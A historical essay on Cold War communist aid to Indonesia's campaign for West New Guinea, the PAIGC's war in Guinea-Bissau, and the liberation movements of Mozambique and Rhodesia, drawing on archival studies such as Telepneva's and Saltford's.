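Khrushchev toured Indonesia in February 1960. In *Copy of N.S. Khrushchev's Notes to the CPSU CC Presidium*, Khrushchev (1960) told his colleagues in Moscow that Sukarno kept hinting, half in jest, at requests that included bombers, cruisers, submarines and a loan for heavy industry. Khrushchev advised against committing to any sum yet, but recommended selling Tu-16 bombers if Sukarno asked, because the Soviet Union no longer made them and Indonesians might judge its friendship by the answer.

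Before leaving Indonesia, Khrushchev granted it a new economic credit of $250 million. According to the CIA's *NSC Briefing Khrushchev Trip to Asia*, he had reportedly been ready to give $400 million to $500 million, although Indonesia had used only about a fifth of its earlier credit.

On 3 January 1961, Indonesian defence minister Abdul Haris Nasution and foreign minister Subandrio asked Khrushchev for arms, three days before his speech on wars of liberation. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Members of the Indonesian Delegation and N.S. Khrushchev* (1961) shows Nasution asking for missiles, modern fighters, equipment for an army division and airfields near West New Guinea, with repayment deferred for six years. Khrushchev offered Tu-16 bombers armed with missiles that could hit ships from a distance.

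Nasution went home with a promise of $450 million in military aid, according to Time's *New Guinea*. The New Zealand Press Association's *Indonesia Buys Arms* reported that the Dutch government was considering the possibility of an attack before April.

The CIA's *Possible Resumption of Soviet Aid to Indonesia* values the Soviet arms agreements at $283 million in 1960, $441 million in 1961 and $95 million in 1962. These three years account for three-quarters of the roughly $1.1 billion in arms that Moscow promised between 1957 and 1964, of which about $860 million arrived. The 1961 agreements were worth eleven times the first Soviet credit to Ghana. About a quarter of the total value was a discount from list prices, and Indonesia was to repay the rest within ten years at 2 per cent interest. Deliveries from communist countries by 1965 included 12 submarines, 16 destroyers, 26 medium bombers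 and 112 jet fighters.

Economic aid arrived far more slowly. Indonesia drew only $105 million of the $332 million Moscow offered, and Soviet aid completed no factories. Subandrio told Khrushchev he regretted spending so much on weapons instead of development. Khrushchev agreed that it was regrettable but thought it necessary for the time being.

### Soviet crews in Indonesian uniforms

Indonesia acquired ships and aircraft faster than it could train crews. In June 1962, Ooms reports, American intelligence counted four operational crews for the twelve submarines and ten for the 26 bombers. Indonesian commanders had advised in January that a full invasion would not be feasible until 1963, but Sukarno wanted the territory before Independence Day, 17 August 1962. He also had a military reason to hurry. The Dutch had begun to arm the Papuans, and Indonesian leaders thought a long jungle war against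 them would be harder than a short one against the small Dutch force.

Soviet sailors manned six of Indonesia's submarines. They wore Indonesian uniforms without badges of rank and had an Indonesian liaison officer on each boat. If war came, the submarines were to sink enemy ships north of New Guinea, where Indonesia planned to land troops from sixty ships carrying 12,000 men. The Dutch had three destroyers, two frigates and two submarines in the area. Ooms thinks the invasion would probably have succeeded.

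There is strong evidence that Soviet crews served in the submarines. Khrushchev, the Soviet commander in Indonesia and two Indonesian naval officers all confirmed the Soviet role, and a Dutch naval message of 7 August 1962 placed "the six Russian boats" under Indonesian command. It is less certain that Soviet crews served in the bombers. Khrushchev wrote that he had sent men for both ships and aircraft, and according to a Dutch intelligence report, Soviet crewmen might fly along to operate the missiles. But a message from the Dutch naval liaison officer in Singapore suggested that Sukarno would accept Soviet crews only in the submarines. Former Soviet officers also claimed that one submarine was within hours of torpedoing a Dutch frigate at Manokwari, but this is in doubt. A frigate was there, but an Indonesian submarine captain insisted that only an Indonesian boat would have operated in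 those waters.

Khrushchev had taken no such risk for Algeria, where he vetoed Chinese volunteers. Ooms argues that Khrushchev preferred an Indonesian victory with Soviet weapons to a settlement arranged by the Americans, which would have reduced his influence in Indonesia after all he had spent there. Secrecy also suited Sukarno, who could present a victory as Indonesia's own.

### How Soviet arms moved Washington

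In January 1961 Khrushchev told Indonesian visitors that the United States was acting as their patron only because they had Soviet help, and that Washington wanted to weaken their friendship with Moscow. His account made Soviet policy look good, but American documents largely support it.

That October Robert Johnson, a National Security Council aide, proposed that Washington "put some real pressure" on the Dutch. His note appears in the U.S. State Department's *Indonesia*, a list of documents on the crisis. He expected the officials responsible for the Far East to agree, but those responsible for Western Europe and international organizations were opposed, and the secretary of state was reluctant. The resulting memorandum may never have reached Kennedy.

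Sukarno soon strengthened Johnson's case by ordering a military mobilization in late 1961 and threatening to invade. The Kennedy administration feared that opposing Indonesia might push it towards communism, according to Simpson (2004) in *Indonesia's 1969 Takeover of West Papua Not by "Free Choice"*, a collection of declassified American documents. The administration sponsored talks in the spring of 1962 while small Indonesian units continued to land in the territory. Kennedy secretly promised the Dutch only that the US Navy would help evacuate the white population. Britain and Australia would not fight for the colony either.

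In July American officials warned Kennedy that Soviet crews might take part in an attack. A Soviet deputy minister denied it when asked directly by a diplomat. According to the Asia-Pacific Solidarity Network (2017), Khrushchev accused Subandrio in his memoirs of revealing the secret to the Americans. Ooms points out that Indonesia stood to gain from leaking it, since Washington would then press the Dutch harder to avoid a war.

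The Dutch cabinet gave way on 15 August without knowing about the Soviet crews. Naval intelligence had seen signs of them but left these out of its reports to ministers, who expected a purely Indonesian attack. The crews could therefore affect Dutch policy only indirectly, by making Indonesia's fleet more dangerous and by alarming Washington. The arms themselves probably mattered more. Washington was already sponsoring talks before the last six submarines arrived in June, so the crews more likely hastened the settlement than caused it.

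Indonesia obtained the territory because the United States feared losing Indonesia to the Soviet Union. The Algerians had tried to exploit the same fear, but their communist ties gained them far less. The United States could also disappoint the Netherlands more easily than France. The outcome was awkward for Khrushchev because Soviet weapons had helped the United States arrange the peace.

### The New York Agreement

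The Netherlands and Indonesia signed the New York Agreement on 15 August 1962. No Papuan representatives took part in the negotiations. The main terms, as Saltford describes them, were these:

- A UN administration would replace the Dutch on 1 October 1962. It could transfer the territory to Indonesia from 1 May 1963.
- By the end of 1969 Indonesia would hold an act of self-determination with UN help. All adult Papuans would have the right to take part, "in accordance with international practice".
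- The UN and Indonesia would guarantee freedom of speech, movement and assembly.
- UN experts would remain after the transfer to help prepare the vote.

Under the Luns Plan the Papuans would have chosen their future before the UN left, but the agreement put Indonesia in control first and let it organize the choice. In the last days of the talks, the Dutch also gave up any mention of a plebiscite or referendum. Before negotiations began, an American official had written that he could not blame the Dutch for doubting Indonesia would allow a genuine vote, but that a promise of one was "the essential face-saving device" they needed. In March 1963 a Dutch official told the Australians that his government cared only about "a facade of respectability".

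The UN stayed for seven months, the shortest period the agreement allowed, and depended on Indonesian cooperation throughout. It banned a Papuan nationalist march planned for 1 December 1962 after Indonesia warned that militias might react violently, then claimed that the organizers had agreed to cancel. Rawlings, the UN commissioner in Biak, reported that he had yet to meet a "thinking, sober, generally responsible Papuan" who saw any good in the coming union with Indonesia. He expected serious resistance and advised the UN to leave before it began.

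After 1 May 1963 Indonesia refused to let the UN experts stay. A Papuan rebellion followed. An American diplomat who visited in 1968 told the British that Indonesia had bombed, shelled and mortared the rebels without ending the revolt.

### The Act of Free Choice

The Bolivian diplomat Fernando Ortiz Sanz arrived with a small UN team in August 1968. He accepted Indonesia's argument that the Papuans were too "primitive" for a referendum, but suggested direct voting in the towns and collective consultation elsewhere. Indonesia rejected this. Committees it controlled selected 1,022 delegates to decide for about 800,000 people. In Biak the Australian journalist Hugh Lunn watched plain-clothes soldiers pick delegates from a small crowd. He also saw them arrest three men who had held up placards calling for a free vote, while Ortiz Sanz, who was present, did not intervene.

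The delegates met in eight assemblies in July and August 1969 and voted publicly and unanimously for West New Guinea to remain part of Indonesia. Several later said that officials had isolated them for weeks, threatened and bribed them, and made them rehearse their speeches. The general in charge, Ali Murtopo, reportedly warned that anyone who chose independence would have his tongue torn out.

On 9 July the American ambassador, Frank Galbraith, estimated that "possibly 85 to 90%" of the Papuan population sympathized with the cause of independence. His predecessor, Marshall Green, had argued that free elections among "stone age, illiterate tribal groups" would be more of a farce than anything Indonesia could rig.

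Saltford answers that Papuans had already voted in direct elections under the Dutch and did so again in Indonesia's general election of 1971. He also cites General Assembly Resolution 1541 of 1960, under which a territory could join another state only after an informed and democratic vote by all adults. If the Papuans had been unready to vote, the resolution would have required a delay. The UN also had experience with such votes, having helped to organize the 1961 plebiscites in British Cameroon, in which well over half a million people voted.

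By 1963 UN officials and the Dutch had privately told Indonesia that they would accept a decision by as few as 800 representatives, without a popular vote. In 1969 the secretary-general reported to the General Assembly that most of the petitions Ortiz Sanz received were pro-Indonesian, although the UN's own files show the opposite. His report also replaced "international practice" with "Indonesian practice". In November the Assembly "took note" of the result, over the protests of some African states led by Ghana. Saltford attributes the lack of interest to Indonesia's importance to the West and to other governments' fear of encouraging separatists at home.

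Saltford concludes that Papuans did not genuinely participate in the vote. Papuans more often call it the "Act of No Choice", according to Inside Indonesia. Indoleft's *KNPB and TPNPB declare their rejection of the 1962 New York Agreement* (2026) reports that the TPNPB, an armed independence group, again rejected the agreement in August 2026 because the governments that made it had excluded Papuans.

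Soviet weapons had helped block the Dutch plan to make the territory independent, but by 1969 Moscow had little to do with Indonesia's conduct. The government that staged the vote was a partner of the United States. Under its 1967 foreign investment law, the American company Freeport Sulphur had already gained concessions on land in the territory containing gold and copper.

### The destruction of Indonesia's communists

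Indonesia had changed sides after an attempted coup in the autumn of 1965. The plotters killed six generals, and the army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party. Simpson estimates that some 500,000 alleged communists died in the purge that followed. General Suharto took power from Sukarno in 1966. Easter finds in *Keep the Indonesian pot boiling* that the United States secretly gave the army intelligence, arms, medicines and radios, and assured it that Britain would not attack while the army was suppressing the party.

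Eight years of Soviet arms deliveries had not given Moscow enough influence to protect the party or keep Sukarno in office. Suharto pressed Japan to halt aid while Sukarno was still president, then raised money from Japan, the United States and other donors for himself, according to The Strategist's *From the bookshelf*, a review of a history based on his government's archives.

Moscow still controlled the supply of spare parts, since the Indonesian navy and air force had received about three-quarters of their equipment from the Soviet Union. It refused to sell any until Indonesia rescheduled its debts, which stood at about $800 million. Most of the aircraft eventually stopped flying, but this gave Moscow little leverage over a government that no longer wanted the weapons. When the Soviet Union agreed in 1967 to sell $10 million worth of parts, Indonesia ordered only half of them. Late in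 1970, Indonesia sold Japan a destroyer and three other vessels, which had cost an estimated $7 million, for about $250,000.

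## Guinea-Bissau, 1961 to 1974

The guerrillas of Guinea-Bissau, a small Portuguese colony in West Africa, received about a thirtieth as much Soviet military aid as Indonesia did and used it to fight for eleven years. By the spring of 1974 they had declared independence, broken Portugal's control of the air, and helped to exhaust the army that was about to overthrow Portugal's dictatorship.

### Why Portugal stayed in Africa

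By the mid-1960s most European governments had given up their African colonies, but Portugal's dictator, António de Oliveira Salazar, would not discuss self-determination. After an uprising in Angola in 1961 he granted colonial subjects equal rights and then enlarged the colonial armies. When India invaded the Portuguese territory of Goa that December, he ordered a vastly outnumbered garrison not to surrender and court-martialled the officers who did. By 1974 Portugal had about 173,000 troops in its African colonies, 43,000 of them in Guinea-Bissau.

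Portugal also controlled the Lajes air base in the mid-Atlantic Azores, which the United States needed. In 1961 President Kennedy broke with earlier American policy and sided with the Soviet Union in the Security Council to condemn Portugal. Salazar's government made clear that it would end the lease on the base if the pressure continued. American forces used Lajes heavily during that summer's Berlin crisis, which strengthened the officials in Washington who did not want to offend Salazar. Telepneva writes that Kennedy kept pressing for reform but took no step that might risk losing the base. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the base seem even more valuable, and in the 1970s President Nixon expanded trade with Portugal. France and West Germany supplied the Portuguese with modern military equipment.

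The base better explains why Washington did not force Portugal to leave Africa than why Portugal wanted to stay. Salazar had been willing to sacrifice a garrison for Goa, so he would probably have fought for Africa even without the base. Rebels in Guinea-Bissau had little chance of getting American weapons in either case.

### Cabral's first patrons

Amílcar Cabral, an agricultural expert from a Cape Verdean family, led the African Party for the Independence of Guinea and Cape Verde (PAIGC, from its Portuguese initials). In 1960 he settled in Conakry, the capital of neighbouring Guinea. He wanted to free Guinea-Bissau and the Cape Verde islands and unite them as one country. Several rival groups in Guinea and Senegal wanted independence for Guinea-Bissau alone, and some objected to the role of Cape Verdeans in Cabral's party.

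In March 1961 Cabral visited the Soviet Union and then Czechoslovakia. He pleased his Soviet hosts by dismissing "African socialism" and insisting that the only real socialism was scientific, but Telepneva finds no evidence that they offered him anything. Czechoslovakia was more willing to help. It had a large arms industry and wanted both sales and prestige. Its ambitious interior minister, Rudolf Barák, was also expanding the foreign intelligence service and often backed African requests to make secret contacts.

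On 1 August 1961 the Czechoslovak leadership approved a monthly allowance, light weapons for 500 guerrillas and a six-month course for a dozen recruits. The same day, the Soviet leadership approved a KGB plan to distract the United States from Berlin, partly by arming rebels in several African colonies, including Guinea-Bissau. The tension over Berlin therefore probably helped Cabral. Soviet money reached him only in 1962, after he returned to Moscow and met Petr Evsiukov of the International Department. Cabral won Evsiukov over at the airport by asking to be called "Comrade" instead of "Señor".

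On 13 August 1961 Miroslav Adámek, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer in Conakry, told Cabral that his request for aid had succeeded and asked him to report on African politics and politicians. Cabral promised to help but warned that he could not do much. Adámek reported this to his superiors as a successful recruitment. They gave Cabral the code name "Secretary" and listed him as a "confidential contact", a category that committed him to very little. Telepneva judges that Cabral used the connection for his own ends and never became an agent.

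### The route through Guinea

In late 1961 the Guinean authorities seized a shipment of Czechoslovak arms when it reached Conakry. Cabral blamed the defence minister, Keita Fodéba, whom he had annoyed by criticizing the army for not growing its own peanuts. He also said that some Guinean leaders wanted to unite the two countries and resented his refusal. His deputy, Aristides Pereira, later recalled that Fodéba did not want to upset West Germany by arming rebels against one of its NATO allies. Moscow could not intervene, because President Touré had just expelled its ambassador.

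Cabral therefore turned to Morocco and Algeria. King Hassan II of Morocco offered him weapons and let arms from other countries pass through his ports, and the PAIGC smuggled the weapons to Conakry in small boats. In January 1963 Guinean customs officers found a dozen automatic rifles in a load labelled as canned fish and arrested four senior party members. They were soon freed, and Guinea let the weapons through once the war had begun.

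Foreign patrons supplied arms for the war but did not start it. The fighting began on 23 January 1963 with an attack on the Portuguese garrison at Tite, in the south. Dauda Bangura, who took part, told Telepneva that his group had acted on its own initiative, and a study of Cabral's letters by the historian Julião Soares Sousa supports his account. Three months earlier, Czechoslovak intelligence had urged Cabral to start with sabotage, but he had refused because he thought it would only bring in Portuguese reinforcements before he was ready.

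The guerrillas could reach the forested south from Guinea by land and by sea, and Portugal never sealed the border as France had sealed Algeria's. In early 1964 Portugal sent 3,000 troops with air support to retake the island of Como, but eventually had to withdraw them.

Sheltering the PAIGC was dangerous for Guinea. On 22 November 1970 about 400 men landed at Conakry from six Portuguese vessels to free prisoners of war, capture Cabral and overthrow Touré. They released the prisoners but could not find Touré, and Cabral was abroad. Touré then asked the Soviet navy to keep ships near the harbour.

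### What the patrons gave

The figures below come from Telepneva, who took them mostly from Soviet and Czechoslovak archives.

| Patron | Help | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia | 2,500 crowns a month, light weapons for 500 men and a training course, worth 1.21 million crowns in all | approved August 1961 |
| Czechoslovakia | Arms worth $1.85 million | 1965 |
| Soviet Union | Cash of $35,000, then $50,000 | 1962, 1963 |
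| Soviet Union | Military aid of 21.7 million roubles and civilian aid of 4.4 million | 1963 to early 1973 |
| Soviet Union | Arms and other support worth 3.8 million roubles | 1973, after Cabral's death |
| Cuba | Military advisers, uniforms, vehicles, sugar and cigars | from 1966 |

Soviet military aid for the whole war came to about 25.5 million roubles, or some $28 million at the official 1961 exchange rate. The PAIGC estimated all Soviet help at $30 million, which is close enough to suggest that both figures are about right.

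The weapons became heavier as the war went on. Recruits began with machine guns and pistols, moved on to mortars, and in 1969 received the Grad-P, a portable rocket launcher developed for North Vietnam. By 1973 almost 2,000 men, about 40 per cent of the PAIGC's army, had trained in the Soviet Union. Most went to Perevalnoe, a camp in Crimea that Moscow built in the mid-1960s for African guerrillas. They learned to use artillery, explosives and anti-aircraft guns, and attended classes on Marxism and the history of slavery. Soviet instructors believed the classes transformed their students, but the veterans Telepneva interviewed more often valued the military skills. Many had already picked up similar political ideas at home.

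Czechoslovakia trained the PAIGC's security officers, and from 1964 it kept an adviser, František Polda, at Cabral's headquarters. Cuban advisers joined him after Cabral impressed Fidel Castro at a conference in Havana in January 1966. The party also made money by selling spare Cuban sugar and Soviet diesel in Guinea.

Cabral lost his connection with China, which had trained some of his first fighters in 1960, because he accepted Soviet help. At a meeting in Cyprus in March 1967, he helped the Soviet Union stop the main Afro-Asian solidarity organization from holding its next conference in Beijing. China broke with the PAIGC and sent money to one of its rivals. The PAIGC could bear the loss because that rival never became a serious force.

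### Sweden's civilian aid

Cabral also won support in Western Europe. In 1968 he met Olof Palme, a leading Social Democrat, in Stockholm, and Sweden then became an important donor of food, clothing and medicine. Norway, Denmark and Finland followed with programmes for the PAIGC and its allies in Angola and Mozambique.

In 1964, after reports that some guerrilla commanders were robbing and abusing villagers, a party congress at Cassaca removed the worst offenders and promised clinics, schools and "people's stores" in the areas the party controlled. Nordic aid later helped supply civilians there, and Telepneva notes that it made the movements less dependent on socialist countries. Soviet officials did not object publicly, but in 1972 their ambassador in Tanzania warned privately that such contacts could spread "bourgeois-liberal reformist" ideas and encourage compromise with the colonial power.

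Aid from Sweden, a capitalist democracy, meant that a movement fighting a NATO member did not have to rely only on communist governments. Cabral could choose among several sources for medicine and cloth, but Sweden sent no weapons, and he still had to go to Moscow for rockets and anti-aircraft missiles.

### The argument over how to fight

Most of Cabral's advisers, like the Soviet military in general, wanted larger operations. Cabral preferred to wear the Portuguese down slowly and keep his losses low.

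The main dispute concerned Madina do Boé, a fort near the Guinean border that blocked the way into the east. The PAIGC attacked it on 11 November 1966 and failed, with heavy losses, including Domingos Ramos, one of Cabral's best commanders and a close friend. Cuban advisers still recommended large operations, including an attack on Bissau, the capital. Cabral told Czechoslovak intelligence in February 1967 that heavy casualties would demoralize his men and damage the party's reputation.

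Polda agreed with the Cubans. In February 1968 he told Cabral that the campaign looked more and more like a "war game". Cabral replied that his forces had no defence against air attack and that he feared reprisal bombing. Polda answered that history would remember him as a great political strategist but a "poor military commander". The PAIGC took the fort a year later with the help of Cape Verdean mortar crews who had trained near Moscow. By then the new Portuguese commander, General António de Spínola, was already giving up some outlying posts, so the victory does not show whether Polda or Cabral was right.

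Soviet officials were divided over Guinea-Bissau, despite the general preference for big operations. In August 1969 one official, probably from military intelligence, wrote that the PAIGC's "liberated areas" were mostly swamp and forest of little importance, and he wanted it to destroy more garrisons. But when Raúl Díaz Argüelles, who ran Cuba's military missions abroad, complained in December 1971 that Cabral cared too much about diplomacy, the Soviet ambassador in Conakry defended Cabral. A Soviet delegation came to discuss strategy soon afterwards. A month later a Cuban adviser said that Havana now accepted that large operations were unreasonable. Castro himself was not convinced and criticized Cabral again in May 1972.

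Cabral had good reasons for caution. Spínola had increased his forces to about 40,000 and recruited up to 10,000 African soldiers, many of them Fula, the people who dominated the east. He also built schools and hospitals to win over villagers. Bangura recalled that the Fula saw that the Portuguese had better weapons and did not believe the PAIGC could win. A failed assault would have confirmed their view. But the slow approach produced a stalemate that frustrated some of Cabral's commanders, and by 1972 he was looking for a weapon to break it.

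### The missiles of 1973

Portugal's air force in the colony had grown steadily since the start of the war. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, it had only a few T-6G propeller planes and light Austers there in 1961, and then sent eight F-86F jet fighters. It made its first real attack on 4 April 1963, near a village where guerrillas had raised their flag and shot at an Auster. Fiat G.91 jets replaced the F-86s in 1967. Balagan's *Flight Plan Africa* describes the slower T-6Gs flying ahead of river patrols to find ambushes, supporting ground troops and searching for guerrilla camps. The PAIGC's heavy machine guns were effective only against low-flying aircraft at close range.

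Cabral learned from news reports on the Vietnam War about the Strela-2, a Soviet missile that one man could fire from his shoulder. He asked for it in May 1972, and Moscow had agreed by November. That autumn, 24 men went to the Soviet Union for a three-month course.

Cabral was killed before they used it. On the night of 20 January 1973, members of his own party stopped his car outside his home in Conakry, and Inocêncio Kani, a naval commander who had trained in the Soviet Union, shot him. The plotters seized Pereira and took him out to sea. The Soviet ambassador persuaded the captain of a Soviet warship to chase them without waiting for permission from Moscow, and the crew rescued Pereira. Most historians think the Portuguese secret police were behind the plot and exploited resentment of the Cape Verdeans in the leadership.

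The chief of the Soviet General Staff, Viktor Kulikov, warned that Guinea and Cuba were both trying to gain control of the leaderless party. Guinean officials had taken over the party's warehouses and proposed sending their own soldiers into the war, an offer Cabral had always refused. Kulikov recommended more Soviet arms to restore the party's confidence, and Moscow nearly doubled its military aid.

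On 28 March 1973 a missile brought down a G.91 and killed its pilot, Almeida Brito. Telepneva calls him the chief of the Portuguese air force and says that Portugal then cancelled all air operations, but both claims seem too strong. Difesa Online describes him as a lieutenant colonel in command of an intervention group, and Portuguese aircraft were soon flying again. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 148741* records that guerrillas shot down a T-6G near Guidaje nine days after Brito's death. The same site's *Accident Fiat G.91R-4 5437, Thursday 31 January 1974* describes the loss of another jet to a missile, whose pilot survived. Volunteers write these entries, so the details may be wrong, but together they make a complete halt very unlikely.

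A Portuguese study in *A Guerra e as Guerras Coloniais na África subsaariana (1914-1974)* finds that the missiles profoundly altered the use of aircraft and made Portuguese air operations less effective. It also finds that they spread a sense of defeat through the Portuguese forces, although Lisbon decided to send reinforcements and continue the war. In May 1973 the guerrillas took Guiledge, an important post on the Guinean border.

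In the same months, more Soviet weapons were arriving, and after Cabral's murder the PAIGC lifted its limits on the use of ammunition, so the capture of Guiledge does not show the effect of the missiles alone. Pedro Pires, a PAIGC commander, credited the missiles with ending the war, which ignores these other changes. But Cabral had told Polda five years earlier that he was holding back partly for fear of bombing. Once that danger shrank, his army began the larger attacks his advisers had wanted. The missiles were probably the most important single cause of this change, even though the known records show that they brought down few aircraft.

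### The war and the Lisbon coup

On 24 September 1973 the PAIGC declared independence at Madina do Boé, and more than forty states quickly recognized the new republic. Marcelo Caetano, who had succeeded Salazar in 1968, sent an envoy to meet its representatives in London in March 1974. The talks stalled because the Portuguese would not discuss independence for Cape Verde. Before they could resume, the Armed Forces Movement, a group of mostly junior officers, overthrew Caetano on 25 April.

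There is strong evidence that the colonial wars helped to cause the coup. The plotters came from an army that had been fighting in Africa for thirteen years, and their manifesto called for a political rather than military solution in the colonies. After the coup, their committee pushed to transfer power quickly to the movements. Spínola had come home in 1973 convinced that Portugal needed a negotiated settlement. Telepneva thinks he also remembered Goa, where Salazar had blamed soldiers for a defeat they could not have prevented. His book arguing for a settlement brought him into open conflict with Caetano weeks before the coup.

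The case that Guinea-Bissau was the decisive war is weaker. The officers' first complaints were about promotions and privileges, and they had also served in Angola and Mozambique. Portugal's military position was worst in Guinea-Bissau, so the war there probably did more than its size would suggest to persuade officers that the wars were hopeless. But there is no evidence that the coup depended on the missiles.

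The coup also separated Moscow's interests from the PAIGC's. The Portuguese Communist Party had entered the new government, and Soviet leaders feared that too much pressure over the colonies would weaken it. They therefore urged the liberation movements to be patient. Spínola, now president, wanted a referendum and would not give up Cape Verde, and the first talks broke down in June. He told Nixon that the Soviets were to blame, although they had been urging the movements to be patient.

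China and the Soviet Union pressed the Viet Minh to make concessions at Geneva in 1954. The PAIGC could hold out more easily because the officers who controlled Lisbon wanted to leave Africa quickly. In July 1974 they forced Spínola to accept the colonies' right to self-determination. Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau's independence on 10 September, and Cape Verde became independent in 1975.

### Who directed the relationship

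Cabral is the best example of Telepneva's argument that African leaders were "agents of their own liberation". He rejected Czechoslovak advice on sabotage and Cuban advice on large attacks, and chose the weapon that changed the war.

Some of her evidence makes African initiative easier to see than Soviet pressure, because she interviewed dozens of PAIGC veterans while the operational files of the KGB and Soviet military intelligence remain closed. The Czechoslovak files are more persuasive. Intelligence officers usually want their superiors to think they have influence, yet these officers repeatedly reported that Cabral had rejected their advice.

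Cabral had much less control over supply. Evsiukov wrote in his memoirs that the Soviet defence minister, Andrei Grechko, once refused Cabral's request for heavy weapons. Evsiukov and the head of military intelligence then arranged for Cabral and his wife to meet Grechko at a state reception, where Grechko was in a good mood and promised to approve the request. The story shows how well Cabral handled powerful men, but also that his army's firepower could depend on the mood of one of them.

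Soviet weapons and training also gave the new state a powerful army. João Bernardo Vieira was one of the commanders whom the Cubans had described in 1971 as impatient with Cabral's tactics. In November 1980 he overthrew the president, Cabral's half-brother Luís, citing the dominance of Cape Verdeans in the government. The coup ended the union of Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde for which Cabral had founded his party.

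## Mozambique and Rhodesia, 1962 to 1980

The Mozambique Liberation Front (FRELIMO), which fought Portugal, received both Soviet and Chinese aid until independence in 1975. The PAIGC in Guinea-Bissau had lost its Chinese aid when its leader, Amílcar Cabral, sided with Moscow, but still won. In neighbouring Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, the nationalists split in 1963. The Soviet Union then armed the Zimbabwe African People's Union (ZAPU), and China armed the Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU). Their armies fought each other as well as the Rhodesian government.

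### Zhou Enlai's tour

China's premier, Zhou Enlai, visited ten African countries between December 1963 and February 1964. He wanted diplomatic recognition and support for a new Afro-Asian conference that would exclude the Soviet Union. In Ghana he announced eight principles of Chinese aid, including loans at low or no interest, no political conditions, and a preference for cheap projects that brought quick results. Chinese experts would live no better than their local colleagues. Moscow charged Ghana and Guinea 2.5 per cent interest, so African governments could easily make the comparison Zhou intended.

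China promised governments aid without conditions, but it treated liberation movements differently. Marcelino dos Santos, FRELIMO's foreign secretary, met Mao Zedong in 1963 and apparently received an offer of money. But according to Telepneva, when FRELIMO's president, Eduardo Mondlane, went to Beijing in early 1964 to settle the matter, China would give nothing unless FRELIMO broke with both Moscow and Washington. Mondlane did not break with either.

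### The fight over the solidarity movement

Moscow and Beijing also competed for control of the Afro-Asian People's Solidarity Organization, whose conferences influenced which movements outsiders took seriously. In 1965 its members met at Winneba in Ghana and agreed to hold their next conference in Beijing. Soviet officials feared that this would push them out altogether. With help from Cabral and other delegates, they reversed the decision at a meeting in Cyprus in March 1967, which also expelled the pro-Chinese groups. China in effect left the organization and then sent money to rivals of the movements Moscow supported, including UNITA in Angola and COREMO, a small Mozambican group.

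In January 1969 the Soviet solidarity committee sponsored a conference in Khartoum, which drew delegates from 56 countries. The conference declared certain movements the only "authentic" representatives of their peoples. The list included FRELIMO and ZAPU but not ZANU. Tanzania and Zambia, whose territory most of these movements needed, refused to attend.

China appealed to race as well as doctrine. In April 1966 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Iakov Malik, told Czechoslovak colleagues that socialist countries had to overcome a general distrust of "whites" in Africa. African students in the Soviet Union had often complained of abuse and violence. When a Ghanaian student died in Moscow in 1963, others protested on Red Square because they believed it was a racist killing. Some students responded by taking up Mao's ideas, and the Soviet authorities expelled those who continued to support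 them openly. China's record was no better, and most African students there left after a Zanzibari student was beaten in March 1962.

These quarrels also affected the movements. After an attack on one of the PAIGC's students in Kiev in December 1963, other students from Guinea-Bissau denounced both the Soviet Union and their party's Cape Verdean leaders. The PAIGC suspended their scholarships. Telepneva thinks such students often used Maoist language to express grievances about privilege at home, so Chinese ideas intensified existing disputes.

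### The Tanzania-Zambia railway

Zambia was landlocked and depended on copper exports, most of which went by rail through Rhodesia. In February 1965 Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, asked China to build a railway from the Zambian copper region to the Tanzanian port of Dar es Salaam. Tanzania and Zambia had already asked the Western powers and the Soviet Union without success, according to *China's Assistance in the Construction of the Tanzania-Zambia Railway*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The American and Soviet governments thought the line made no economic sense, according to the South China Morning Post's *50 years on, Chinese role in Africa's Freedom Railway*.

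The three governments signed the railway agreement in September 1967, and Rhodesia did not close the Zambian route until 1973, although the newspaper presents the railway as a response to that closure. By 1967, Rhodesia's white leaders had declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule, which made the old route look much less safe.

Although Zhou preferred cheap projects with quick results, China lent 988 million yuan, about $400 million, for the railway without interest. *The TAZARA Railway* gives the terms as repayment over thirty years, from 1983 to 2012, after ten years' grace. The loan was worth nearly five times the two Soviet credits to Ghana combined. China sent about 50,000 technicians and workers, who helped build 1,860 kilometres of track, with 320 bridges and 22 tunnels. By the ministry's count, 64 Chinese died during construction and the technical work that followed.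 The line opened fully in July 1976.

In 1978 Zambia reopened its route through Rhodesia because the new railway and the port could not carry enough, so the ministry overstates the railway's success when it claims that it smashed a South African blockade and gave Zambia a reliable route to the sea. But the railway gave China great influence with two host states that southern African movements needed. Weapons for these movements usually landed at Dar es Salaam, and those bound for fronts further west then had to cross Zambia, which did not let them through until October 1966.

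When Mondlane visited Moscow that November, he complained to Soviet officials about China's "anti-Soviet tactics" at conferences, but said FRELIMO could not criticize Beijing openly without offending its Tanzanian hosts.

### Why Moscow distrusted Mondlane

Three small exile groups formed FRELIMO in Dar es Salaam in June 1962, with Nyerere's encouragement, and elected Mondlane president. He was a chief's son from southern Mozambique who had studied sociology in the United States, worked for the United Nations and married a white American, and he knew members of the Kennedy administration. *Mediators of Liberation* (Telepneva 2017) shows how his rivals used this background against him. David Mabunda, FRELIMO's first general secretary, told the Soviet ambassador that people in American pay were replacing the movement's "progressive elements".

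The accusation had some basis. Mondlane had put Leo Milas in charge of information and security. Milas claimed to be Mozambican but was an American named Leo Clinton Aldridge. In 1963 the Ford Foundation gave nearly $100,000 for a school for Mozambican refugees in Dar es Salaam, and the CIA gave Mondlane $60,000. None of this proves that he took American orders. He was also asking communist governments for help, and he later expelled Milas.

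Dos Santos did most to reassure Moscow about Mondlane. He was a poet with friends in the Portuguese and French communist parties, and Soviet officials had known him since the 1950s. In May 1963 he told one of them that Mondlane was the only man who could unite the movement, because of his education, American contacts and skin colour. He said that he and his friends would work inside the movement and "direct it along the correct path". Oscar Kambona, a Tanganyikan minister whom Soviet diplomats trusted, also vouched for Mondlane.

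Aid began in 1964 and grew slowly. The table draws on both of Telepneva's studies.

| Source | Help to FRELIMO | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Humanitarian aid and 40 places on military courses | 1964 |
| Bulgaria | Weapons and war material worth 170,000 leva, civilian aid worth 100,000 | 1965 |
| Czechoslovakia | Second-hand weapons and war material worth 1 million crowns | June 1965 |
| China | Small arms, cash and instructors in Tanzania | from the mid-1960s |
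| Soviet Union | Grad-P rocket launchers | 1972 |
| Soviet Union | Strela-2 anti-aircraft missiles | approved 1973 |

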